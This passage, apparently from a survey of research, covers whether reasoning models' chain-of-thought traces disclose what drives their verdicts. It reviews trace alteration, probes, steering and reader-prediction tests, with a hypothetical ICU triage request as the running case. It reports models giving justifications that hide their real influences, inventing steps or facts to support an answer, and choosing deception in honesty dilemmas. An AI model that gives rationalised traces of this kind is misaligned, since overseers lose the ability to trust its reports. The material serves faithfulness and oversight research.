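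The opposite error can also occur, because a model may rely less on altered text than it would on its own. Kang and colleagues found signs of this when GPT-OSS-20B added three-digit numbers. They prepared 256 traces in a fixed format that built up each sum in steps. For example, where the model had to add 30 to 511, they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the next number became 641. Across several steps, the model's next output followed the altered number 39.3 per cent of the time. When it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original, which was no longer in the sentence it was supposed to copy from.

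When the model continued writing after the change, it openly corrected the error in 73.3 per cent of 60 sampled continuations and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3 per cent. In the remaining 23.3 per cent, it reached the correct sum without mentioning the error. Sometimes it invented an extra step, such as adding 500 and then subtracting 325, to get from the altered line to the right total. In those cases, the answer must have come from something other than the written steps that justified it.

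This evidence may understate how much the model normally depends on its written steps, because the alteration itself may have made the model stop depending on them. Kang and colleagues tested this with attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 unaltered problems and imposed them on the altered ones, which forced the model to draw on the altered number as it would normally draw on a correct one. At the second addition step, the model followed the alteration 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when it could adjust its attention. Imposing patterns from other altered problems gave 14.7 per cent, so imposing a pattern doesn't by itself explain the rise.

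The model therefore seems to rely on this written number in ordinary runs, but less so after someone changes it. A researcher who only changed the number and saw the correct answer would have mistaken a step the model used for a rationalisation. The evidence is narrow, since the effect was weaker at most of the other steps and a model can do sums like these with little or no writing. Fixing a model's attention is also an intervention, and it may create a dependence that doesn't exist in ordinary runs. Kang and colleagues accept that experiments in general may be unable to show how a model works when nobody is intervening.

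In the triage case, the direction of the researcher's error probably depends on what she changes. The model can detect that an altered sum is wrong, but a well-written argument for the other side contains no mistake to detect, and the moral transplants give no sign that the models discounted it. If she instead changes one number in the model's own trace, so that the rule saves 900 life-years where the request implies 90, the model may ignore the change for the same reason that GPT-OSS-20B ignored the altered sums. She might then wrongly conclude that life-years didn't matter to the verdict.

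Resampling avoids much of this problem because the model writes every continuation itself. But it introduces its own bias when the researcher keeps only the runs in which the replacement sentence differs in meaning from the original. The model took a less usual path in those runs, so their verdicts may be unusual for reasons other than the changed sentence.

### When influence and disclosure come apart

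Influence and disclosure need separate tests. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran both on the same models in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, using multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school reasoning and graduate-level science. Most of these are what they call soft-reasoning tasks, on which earlier work had found that a trace improves accuracy little. The questions have correct answers, but many require judgement more than calculation, so they are somewhat closer to triage than arithmetic problems are.

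They measured the trace's influence by forcing an answer after every step and tracking the probability of the model's final answer. Distilled models, which learn from traces written by a stronger reasoning model, ended with a different answer from their initial one in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary instruction-following models and 24 per cent for models that had acquired their reasoning through reinforcement learning. So a built-in thinking mode doesn't guarantee that the trace will often change the answer. When the reinforcement-learning models did change an answer, though, they were more likely than the ordinary models to be correcting a mistake.

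In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often rose sharply at the end of the trace. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole trace was necessary. Garcia's results suggest that the last step may instead often state the answer, which the forced answer then repeats. Removing that statement would help decide between the two readings. The distilled models also started out less certain than the others, so many of their changes were probably first decisions rather than reversals.

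To measure disclosure, they used two hints like Young's, namely the Stanford professor's opinion and the answer in the metadata. When a hint changed the answer, they used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the trace disclosed that the model relied on it. They call a trace without this disclosure unfaithful, which is a narrower use of the word because it covers only disclosure.

In two of the distilled models, the hinted answer often wasn't highly probable before the model wrote anything. Its probability rose as the trace went on, although the trace never acknowledged the hint. The hint therefore seems to have influenced the answer through the argument in the trace rather than settling it beforehand, as the director's unmentioned remark does in the invented trace about unreliable forecasts.

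The opposite also occurred on the science questions, where QwQ-32B's traces acknowledged the hint, but the hinted answer was already highly probable at the start and stayed so. This resembles the invented trace that openly defers to the director without influencing the verdict. The evidence for a lack of influence is weaker here, because a steady probability shows only that the model's own text didn't change it. The researchers would have had to transplant a different text to find out whether that would have changed it.

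### Turning points that change nothing

Readers naturally take a turn from one side to the other in a long trace as a sign that the question was open. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested such turns in four open-weight reasoning models as they decided whether to refuse or comply with requests. Some requests were harmful, and others were harmless but liable to trigger a refusal.

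For each request, Ri and colleagues sampled eight traces, cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement among the eight responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each response were decided by a coin toss. Even at the 20 per cent cut, the average was below 0.2 in every model. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace.

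Agreement between responses is not enough to support that conclusion. Eight responses generated from the same beginning of a trace may all comply, while eight generated from the full trace all refuse. Both sets would score zero, even though the later text had reversed the outcome. The score would rule this out only if the model generated a new continuation of the reasoning, through to its end, before each response. Comparing q at 20 per cent with q at 100 per cent for the same trace would be a more direct test.

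Two further results support the conclusion. When Ri and colleagues turned thinking on, between 70 and 97 per cent of requests kept the same majority outcome as without it, depending on the model and the type of request. Each model also got better at either refusing harmful requests or accepting harmless ones but worse at the other, so the changes weren't clear improvements.

The other result concerns turns, the points where a trace changes sides. Three language models labelled every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Ri and colleagues cut the traces just before and just after each turn and sampled 100 final responses from each point. They called the outcome locked if at least 95 of the 100 responses sampled from before the turn had the same outcome. The outcome was locked at about 74 per cent of the turns, so in most cases the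 model appeared to be weighing both sides when almost every response would already have come out the same way.

The same procedure would work on a trace about intensive-care beds. If 97 of 100 responses sampled from just before the model argues for the life-years rule reject it, and 97 of 100 sampled from just after do too, that passage didn't affect the verdict. An earlier passage may still have produced the 97 per cent rejection rate.

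Models may commit less early on triage than on refusals. Developers train them intensively to recognise requests they should refuse, and Ri and colleagues point out that many requests are clear enough to settle at once. Developers probably don't train models in a comparable way on the life-years rule. But Madur's five models already agreed on pandemic triage before thinking, so models may have a firm first leaning there too.

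A fifth of a 20,000-token deliberation is 4,000 tokens, enough to set out the life-years argument, test it on several patients and reject it. If models commit after a certain share of the trace, a long deliberation could contain a good deal of reasoning that affects the verdict. But nearly all of the reasoning would come too late if they commit after the first few hundred tokens regardless of the trace's length. Forcing models to answer at different points in very long traces on contested dilemmas could distinguish these possibilities, but the experiments so far have used shorter tasks or different questions.

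## Reading the model's internal activity

A probe reads the model's internal activity as the model writes, without interrupting it to force an answer. For every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The probe learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model will approve the life-years rule.

Researchers need access to a model's internal activity, so the evidence comes from open-weight models. Most of it concerns exam questions, mathematics and the use of software tools. The studies of moral reasoning mainly use everyday scenarios and textbook dilemmas, with a few policy questions. None of them follows a long deliberation on a contested policy.

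### Training and testing a probe

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 requests about rules for sharing out scarce care. She runs the model on each one, records the verdict, and saves the numbers from one layer at the last token of the request, before the trace begins. Call this list x. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results to get a total w·x, and converts the total into a probability:

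probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the recorded verdicts on, say, 800 of the requests. The researcher then tests the probe on the other 200. With thousands of weights and only 800 examples, a probe can fit its training cases almost perfectly without having learned anything general, so the researcher judges it only by its score on the 200 it wasn't trained on.

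A probe may predict the model's verdicts on new requests without detecting a leaning in the model. If the model rejects most rules that mention disability, a probe that only detects the word "disability" will score well. The researcher can check for this by training another classifier on the words of the requests alone. If that classifier does just as well, the probe gives no evidence of a leaning beyond what anyone could predict from the request.

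A leaning that develops over thousands of tokens may not be readable from any single token. Boppana and colleagues found that probes reading one token partway through a model's trace predicted its final answer at near chance. An attention probe, which learns which earlier tokens to draw on and combines their activations, predicted the answer successfully.

### Readable information and used information

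A probe may read information that the model doesn't use. After the authority's request, the model's internal activity probably encodes that the regional medical director is a woman, because the model may have to write "she". A probe could detect this even if it had no effect on the verdict.

Steering tests whether such information can affect behaviour. The researcher averages the internal activity over cases that ended in "yes", does the same for cases that ended in "no", and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v. While the model runs, she adds this direction to its activity h:

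h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards "no". If the push changes the verdict, and a push of similar strength along an unrelated direction doesn't, the tested direction has a causal effect on the verdict.

This still doesn't show that the direction determined the verdict in an ordinary run, because a strong push may create a state that the model never reaches by itself. Researchers can also remove the direction (ablation) and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places.

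### Recall questions and hard science

Boppana and colleagues used probes to look for performative reasoning, in which a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. They trained attention probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict each model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same portion of each reasoning trace and named the final answer if the text already indicated one.

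On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes were accurate from the beginning of the trace, long before Gemini could predict the answer from the text. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, both methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The gap measure below compares how fast the two accuracies rise over the trace. A value near zero means they rise at about the same rate.

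| Model | Gap on recall questions | Gap on science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between recall and science questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap on science questions is still about half the gap on recall questions, so even on hard questions the text can lag behind what probes can read from the internal activity. Boppana and colleagues didn't alter that activity, so the probes show when the answer became predictable, but not what produced it.

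One recall question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90 per cent probability to one option as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had processed the question. The model still generated a trace about needing to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same.

Second thoughts in the text appear to be only a partial guide to where the answer was still open. According to the paper's summary, backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe shows large shifts in confidence, but the paper's counts show a weaker link. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. These traces contained 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

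The timing was inconsistent too. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on recall questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times, but this wasn't true for the science questions. In GPT-OSS-120B, reconsiderations tended to appear in the text before the internal shift. A "but wait" in a trace about intensive-care beds is therefore weak evidence that the model was still undecided, and readers can't use it to tell when the model changed its mind, if it did.

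### Where an answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which three open models commit to an answer on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in that answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raised this confidence most. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the model usually settled on its answer abruptly.

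The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. It came 13 to 23 per cent of the way through the trace in Google's Gemma 4, and 43 to 68 per cent of the way through in GPT-OSS-20B. Before the boundary, a model sometimes settled on another answer with fair confidence and later dropped it. Afterwards, confidence in the final answer stayed high, even though the text still contained plenty of hedging and rechecking.

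Scalena and colleagues left out every question that the model answered correctly without a trace, so these percentages don't show how often a trace matters. A triage verdict fixed before the trace began would resemble the cases they excluded.

They also tested the boundary by altering numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when the changes came after it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer in 27 and 72 per cent of runs respectively. This is causal evidence about the text, but the comparison favours finding a larger effect before the boundary. The traces with late errors still contained all the sound reasoning from before the boundary, whereas the traces with early errors stopped there, so the model had no later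 text in which to recover. The later part can also affect the outcome, since changing half of its numbers changed the answer in 28 per cent of runs.

Forcing the model to answer after every sentence takes a lot of compute, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect when an answer had settled. Probes trained on mathematics also worked on logic and science. They signalled too early in at most 21 per cent of traces, but usually missed the exact sentence where the answer settled.

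According to the paper, a commitment point may not exist in tasks without a single clear answer. The health authority requires a yes or no, which gives researchers one answer to track. But a model could settle on "yes" early and spend the next 10,000 tokens deciding whether forecasts of life expectancy may take disability into account. The forced answer would stay "yes" even as the policy the model recommended changed.

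### Decisions readable before the first word

Some of a model's choices can be predicted from its internal activity before its reasoning trace begins. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained simple probes to predict this choice in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, from the activity just before the first token of the trace. For both models, on two collections of requests, the probes ranked a random case with a tool call above a random case without one more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

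An outsider could guess many of these decisions too. If a user asks about the weather and a weather tool is available, the model will probably call it. The high scores alone therefore don't show that the model had already decided. About 5 per cent of the way into the trace, the reading also became less accurate, but it was nearly perfect by the end.

Steering gives stronger evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues used the model's activity before the trace to compute the direction between tool calls and other replies, then added or subtracted that direction in 100 new cases per condition. They report flip rates of 7 to 79 per cent overall. The table shows results for the strongest settings, with thinking on.

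| Model | Collection of requests | Tool calls suppressed, % | Tool calls induced, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no decision changed. The tool-call direction therefore has a causal effect on the decision. But the steering continued while the model wrote, so this doesn't show that the state before the trace fixed the decision. On the When2Call requests, the strongest steering suppressed 49 per cent of Qwen3-4B's tool calls with thinking on and 18 per cent with thinking off. Part of the effect may have passed through the trace, although a trace also gives the researchers more tokens to steer.

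In one case, a user asked the model to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it described the same obstacle in its trace, but then treated the volume control as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models compared the steered responses with the ordinary ones. They agreed on how to classify 161 cases in which steering had induced a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call, and in another 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Of the 88 agreed cases in which steering had suppressed a call, only four involved invention. More often, the model hedged at length or wavered between the two actions. The task may explain much of this difference, since a model that calls a tool without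 the necessary details has to make them up, whereas one that declines can ask for them.

The suppressed calls are closer to what might happen in triage. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model normally searched for one straight away. Under steering, it raised the concern in its trace that the user hadn't named a state, then asked for more information. The request looks reasonable, so a reader of the trace would have no cause to suspect another influence. Similarly, if the director's remark had influenced the model towards "no" on the life-years rule, the model could raise doubts in its trace about forecasts of life expectancy. But a model can read the director's remark and mention it, while it may be unable to detect a direction that a researcher adds to its activity. These traces therefore show that a model can justify its response without mentioning what influenced it,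 but they don't show how often it would hide an ordinary influence.

### What to expect from the triage case

If a trained aversion to ranking patients by age decides the verdict, "no" may be readable in the model's internal activity by the end of the request, as a remembered fact would be. Madur's five models agreed before thinking, which is some evidence for this. A verdict that depends on the winter forecast should become readable only as the model works out the forecast. Since the request raises both issues, a likely pattern is an early leaning that the forecast later strengthens or reverses.

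Larger models may lean toward an answer earlier. Among DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller models trained on its traces, answers to recall questions could generally be read from internal activity sooner in the larger models, probably because they hold more knowledge. It is unknown whether the same is true of moral preferences.

An early leaning can also be overturned, even when the probe reads it with high confidence. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a Python command. DeepSeek-R1 first followed the rules of an older version of the language, and the probe's confidence in the matching answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38, the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading moved to another answer. A model could likewise lean towards the life-years rule for several thousand tokens, then turn away from it after recognising that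 the rule ranks some disabled patients last.

The trace may still determine the verdict even if a probe of the model's internal activity can predict that verdict every time before the trace begins. Suppose a model has no preference when it finishes reading the request, but always goes on to consider the patient with the congenital condition, and always rejects the rule because of her. A probe could learn that requests of this kind end in "no" and predict the verdict correctly, although the model would have said "yes" without the argument. To distinguish this model from one that had already decided, the researcher must also force an answer at the start or replace the trace.

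### Scoring a probe without a correct answer

A probe is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it gives "no" a probability of 90 per cent in 100 cases, about 90 of them should end in "no". In mathematics or science, researchers can compare the probe's prediction with both the correct answer and the model's answer. For the life-years rule, they can compare it only with the model's later verdict, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would predict that verdict without showing whether it is right.

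This limits what researchers can learn from cutting a trace short. Boppana and colleagues calculated the effect of stopping DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions once the probe was 95 per cent confident. Using the probe's prediction as the answer kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. They could therefore conclude that most of the missing text had contributed little to accuracy. On triage, the same test could show that the verdict usually stayed the same, but not whether the missing text would have improved the judgement.

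The model's verdict on the same request can also vary between runs, so a single run is a poor test of a probe. If the model answers "no" in 60 of 100 runs, the best estimate a probe can give before the trace begins is a 60 per cent chance of "no". A probe that predicts "no" will then be wrong in four runs out of ten, even if it reads the model's activity correctly. A better test is to run each request many times and compare the probe's estimate with the share of "no" verdicts.

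She also needs requests that lead to both verdicts. If the model rejects 95 per cent of the proposed rules, a probe that always predicts "no" will be right 95 per cent of the time without using the model's internal activity at all. If a probe predicts "yes" early in a run that ends in "no", the model's judgement may have changed or the probe may have been wrong. Making the model answer at that same point can help her tell which. If that answer is also "yes", a change in judgement becomes more likely.

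### Rules and consequences inside the model

Probes can look for moral considerations as well as verdicts. For example, they could help test whether arguing from patients' rights involves different internal activity from arguing from life-years saved. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether everyday actions were acceptable. Some questions cited a social rule, and others asked the model to consider the effects on those involved. The models answered without producing a reasoning trace.

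In each model, one direction separated the two framings and another separated actions labelled acceptable from those labelled unacceptable. In Qwen2.5-7B, the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with acceptability. The models therefore don't seem to represent rules simply as strictness and consequences as leniency.

Steering Qwen2.5-7B along the framing direction changed the relative probability of "acceptable" and "unacceptable", with effect sizes of 0.4 to 1.7 standard deviations depending on the type of question. Two random directions also had some effect, but less than half as much. This is causal evidence that the framing direction can influence a moral judgement. But the change in actual verdicts was small, with overall accuracy rising from 61.3 to 65.0 per cent. Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect, so Shi doesn't claim that the model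 needs them.

The framing direction may also not capture a style of moral reasoning. On 32 questions with new wording, the probe identified the framing correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a simple keyword search. When the prompt was neutral, the reading had no detectable relation to whether the model argued from rules or consequences (r = −0.06). The direction may mainly reflect how the question was asked. That could still matter to the health authority, because asking whether the rule respects equal treatment may affect the verdict differently from asking how many life-years it saves.

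### Shifts between ethical theories

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tracked how moral reasoning developed as GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judged 1,200 short scenarios in four prescribed steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the text drew on each. The leading theory changed in 55 to 58 per cent of transitions between steps, and stayed the same throughout in only 16 to 18 per cent of traces.

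These shifts have more innocent explanations than a search for any argument that fits. The leading theory often received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change in emphasis could put another theory first. All three models also moved towards utilitarian reasoning at the third step, when prompted to consider several perspectives. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, confining step-by-step reasoning to one theory lowered accuracy from 60.8 to 53.4 per cent. A trace that moves from equal claims to life-years may therefore just reflect consideration of both.

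Judgements did seem easier to change when the trace had shifted between theories. Huang and colleagues challenged 40 judgements from the two open models, using three kinds of persuasion on each. The models reported changing or modifying their judgement in 88 per cent of challenges when the trace had shifted and 68 per cent when it had been consistent. The difference is less certain than it would be with 120 independent challenges, because each judgement was challenged three times. Appeals to authority worked at least 95 per cent of the time in both groups, so keeping to one theory would probably not stop a model from deferring to the medical director's opinion.

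Probes on the two open models could partly predict the mix of theories at each step. Compared with a baseline that used only the step's typical mix, their error was 22 per cent lower in Llama and 17 per cent lower in Qwen. The probes did best at the 63rd of 81 layers in Llama and the 17th layer in Qwen, though they did almost as well at many others.

The steering results don't establish that the models use this information. Without steering, traces that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate than the others in both models. Steering at the best layers for reading increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but turned a 1.3-point advantage into a 0.2-point deficit in Llama. These small changes are hard to interpret because the steered models ran in a compressed form and the unsteered ones didn't. Huang and colleagues also estimated that steering would reduce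 the shifts most at the sixth layer in Llama and the first in Qwen, far from the best layers for reading. They based this estimate on applying a probe to altered stored activity, so it doesn't establish what the models would have written.

### The hospital setting and the moral question

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes questions closer to the health authority's. Its 54 prompts cover a lifeboat triage, healthcare policy and 31 variants of the trolley problem. The researchers used Transluce, a tool that lists active neurons (single units inside the model) with AI-written descriptions, and counted a neuron as ethical if its description matched a fixed set of terms.

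In every group of prompts, about 5 per cent of the listed neurons met this rule. When the list was ordered by strength of activity, the first ethical neuron typically came third in the trolley variants. It came fifth for the lifeboat and 43rd for healthcare policy. Neurons and groups of neurons near the top often had descriptions that matched the setting, such as railways, medicine or law.

One explanation is that the vocabulary of the setting steers the moral judgement, so a request full of hospital terms might lead to a different verdict from the same request in the language of rights. Another is that the neurons simply respond to words in the prompt, and a good judgement about intensive care needs medical knowledge anyway. The rankings are also fragile. When Dasdan and colleagues reclassified one neuron, the typical position of the first ethical neuron in the trolley variants fell from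 third to sixth or seventh. They did not test non-moral prompts for comparison. Each neuron's score also combined its activity during the prompt and the response, so an ethical neuron could rank high because the model had started writing about ethics.

Dasdan and colleagues make no causal claim. They distinguish how common ethical neurons are and how high they rank from whether those neurons affect the verdict, which the list can't show. To test whether the hospital vocabulary matters in the triage case, a researcher would have to suppress the medical neurons, leave the request unchanged, and see whether the model still answers "no".

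## What a reader can infer from the deliberation

An official at the health authority can read the model's trace, but she can't inspect the model's neurons or restart it from the middle of the trace. She may use the text to predict the model's verdict on a different rule or a worse shortage. Researchers can measure how well a trace supports such predictions by asking people or other language models to read it and predict the model's verdicts.

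### Two prediction tests

In the simpler test, a reader sees the request and the trace and predicts the verdict. If the trace contains the deciding reasons, she should do better than someone who has seen only the request. But a rationalisation can also pass this test. In the invented trace about equal claims, the reasoning is so plainly against the life-years rule that any reader would correctly predict "no", even though the medical director's remark had settled the answer.

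In the second test, the reader sees the original request, the model's verdict and an altered request, and predicts the verdict on the altered one. Some readers also see the original trace. If the alteration deletes the director's remark, a reader who trusts the trace about equal claims will predict another "no", because the patients' claims haven't changed, but the model's verdict will be "yes". The faithful trace, about the patient with the congenital condition, would help her more, because she could predict from it that deleting the remark changes nothing and that leaving disability out of the forecasts changes the answer to "yes". This test is stronger because a false reason can fit the original verdict and still lead readers to predict wrongly once the real cause changes.

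Readers can guess many answers without any trace, so researchers need to measure the improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express it as a share of the improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If readers predict 70 of 100 altered cases correctly without the explanation and 79 with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

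The result depends on which alterations the researchers choose. If they vary only the number of beds, they may never catch the trace about equal claims. The test also measures whether a trace discloses what drove the answer, not whether the trace influenced it. For example, the invented trace that openly defers to the director would help a reader, even though deleting it wouldn't change the model's answer.

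### Honesty at a price

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, ran the simpler test on everyday moral conflicts in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting him means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. In another, a player finds a bug that would win her a match and the prize money. The model chose between an honest and a deceptive option, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each with no reasoning, after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning, and after reasoning with no set length.

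Without reasoning, six open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families favoured honesty in about 80 per cent of cases, and less often when honesty meant a greater loss. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with a built-in thinking mode, more honest, but the level of thinking made almost no difference. Deliberation seems to have the opposite effect on people. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people more honest.

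Gemini 3 Flash read reasoning traces from Gemma 3 27B and predicted whether Gemma would choose honesty or deception, using three differently worded prompts. Half of the traces ended in honesty and half in deception. Any trace that gave away the decision was cut just before the sentence that did so. The shortened traces averaged 996 words. Gemini correctly predicted about 97 per cent of the honest choices but only about 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, even though Gemma gave its choices a probability above 0.9.

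The traces did carry information, although the paper describes the second figure as no better than chance. With 100 traces of each kind, a coin toss would get about half of the honest cases wrong, whereas Gemini would get only 3 wrong. Gemini would predict deception 56 times and be right 53 times, and would predict honesty 144 times and be right 97 times. A reader who expected deception was therefore nearly always right, but almost half of the deceptive choices followed traces that looked as if they would end in honesty.

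The dilemmas themselves may account for some of the 97 per cent. A reader who saw only the story of the manager and the teammate might also guess that the model would recommend honesty. Yuan and colleagues give no figure for readers who saw only the dilemmas, so their result can't show how much the trace added.

The structure of Gemma's traces helps explain the missed cases. Gemma usually lists the advantages and drawbacks of honesty, then those of deception, before deciding. In one dilemma, a babysitter has given a vegetarian couple's child a chicken sandwich, and the parents ask who ate it. She can tell the truth or claim that she ate it herself. In Gemma's trace, the advantages of lying include protecting the child and keeping the job, and the drawbacks include loss of integrity and the risk of discovery. The shortened trace ends by describing a conflict between ethical responsibility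 and financial necessity. Gemma then recommends the lie, mainly to protect the child.

The reason the model gave was in the trace, but only as one item in a long list, and no reader could have known from the list how much weight it would carry. A deliberation on intensive-care beds that covers life-years, disability and public trust could leave an official equally uncertain about how much each one will matter.

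The cut also removed the passage with Gemma's explanation of its choice, so an official with the whole text would know more than these readers did. But she still couldn't tell whether the aim of protecting the child had determined the choice or only sounded like a good reason for it. In a second version of the test, Yuan and colleagues kept the first 1,000 words of each trace, which probably included the decision in many cases.

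| Model that wrote the traces | Honest choices predicted, % | Deceptive choices predicted, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95 | 70 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 99 | 81 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 93 | 73 |

Deceptive choices remained harder to predict in all three models.

### Stable answers or better arguments?

If readers can't predict many of the choices, the arguments may not be what makes longer reasoning more honest. Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers occupy larger and more stable regions of a model's possible internal states than deceptive ones. Each new token moves the model to a new state, so continued writing would tend to move it out of a deceptive region and into an honest one, whatever arguments it wrote. They present this as a partial explanation and don't claim that the arguments have no influence.

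They tested stability by rewording each dilemma, having the model write four more traces for the same dilemma, and adding a little random noise to the model's internal activity as it wrote. In all three tests, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

At least for the repeated traces, this asymmetry follows from the totals. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are honest and 8 of these flip on a second run. The two runs differ only by chance, so changes from deception to honesty should be as common as the reverse. About 8 of the 20 deceptive answers should therefore flip too, a rate of 40 per cent compared with 10 per cent for the honest answers. The rarer answer will look more fragile in any experiment of this kind, whatever the shape of the model's internal states. The same reasoning applies to rewording if the original wording is one version among several.

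The effect of the noise also reveals less than it seems to. Noise had little effect when the model answered immediately, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because noise added only once was too weak, whereas noise accumulates over many tokens of reasoning. But noise during reasoning also changes which words the model writes, so it may have flipped answers by giving the model a different argument to read.

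Forced answers provide better evidence. Yuan and colleagues took traces in which reasoning had changed the model's answer, half ending in honesty and half in deception, and made the model answer after every sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, stretches of consecutive honest answers were longer on average than stretches of deceptive ones, even in traces that ended in deception. Because the sample was balanced, a surplus of honest endings can't explain the difference.

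They also took the internal states at the end of two traces that had led to the same answer, moved in small steps from one to the other, and checked whether the answer's probability stayed above one half. It always did between honest traces, but between deceptive traces it did so on 84 per cent of the paths in Gemma 3 12B and 50 per cent in Olmo 3 7B, which suggests gaps between separate deceptive regions. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, gaps appeared only when the researchers added noise. The intermediate states are artificial, and a model may never pass through them while it writes.

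A content-based explanation is that the arguments the models write influence their verdicts. Training may lead the models to write more or stronger arguments for honesty than for deception, and each argument for honesty would make an honest verdict more likely. Longer traces would then lead to more honesty, and honest stretches would lengthen as the arguments built up. The readers' failures are also consistent with this explanation, because a list of considerations can affect the model without revealing how the model weighs them.

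Filler text of the same length, with no argument in it, would help distinguish the two explanations. It should also increase honesty if writing alone moves a model towards stable answers, but not if the increase depends on the arguments. Yuan and colleagues report no such control. In Reblitz-Richardson's workplace dilemmas, reasoning reduced norm-breaking more than filler did, so writing alone can't explain the whole effect there, though the instruction may have contributed.

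They also make different predictions about a trace that contains only arguments for the lie. The content-based account predicts more deception, while the stability account predicts that the model will still tend to drift towards honesty. The transplants in *MOREBENCH* support the content-based account, since most verdicts changed when an expert's opposing argument replaced the model's own. But those arguments also included a recommendation, which the models could have copied.

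Some of the increase in honesty fits neither explanation. Yuan and colleagues found that asking the model to deliberate was often enough to make its answer honest before it had written anything. In those cases, neither the arguments in the deliberation nor the act of writing them could have caused the change.

Traces that end in honesty do differ from those that end in deception in at least one way. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini compare pairs of traces and pick the one that kept to a single direction from its opening to the decision. It picked the honest trace in 68 per cent of comparisons on average. Traces that ended in deception reversed course more often, and a late reversal is hard to predict from the text before it.

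Neither answer to the triage question is honest or deceptive. If the stability account is right, a long deliberation would move the model towards whichever verdict it gives most reliably, which might be "no" to any rule that ranks patients. The official would then read a careful case against the life-years rule and conclude that its arguments produced the verdict, when the verdict came mostly from the model's default.

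### Predicting answers to altered cases

Mayne and colleagues ran the second, stronger test on 18 models, mainly using the short explanations that models give to users. Six of their seven question sets require factual predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The seventh contains moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine, trolley-style cases in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. In the factual sets, an altered case differed from the original in at most two features.

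Explanations helped readers predict every model's answers, with a normalised gain of 11 to 37 per cent. Their accuracy in predicting GPT-5.2's answers rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent. This is evidence, from ordinary cases without planted hints, that models' explanations contain information about how they decide.

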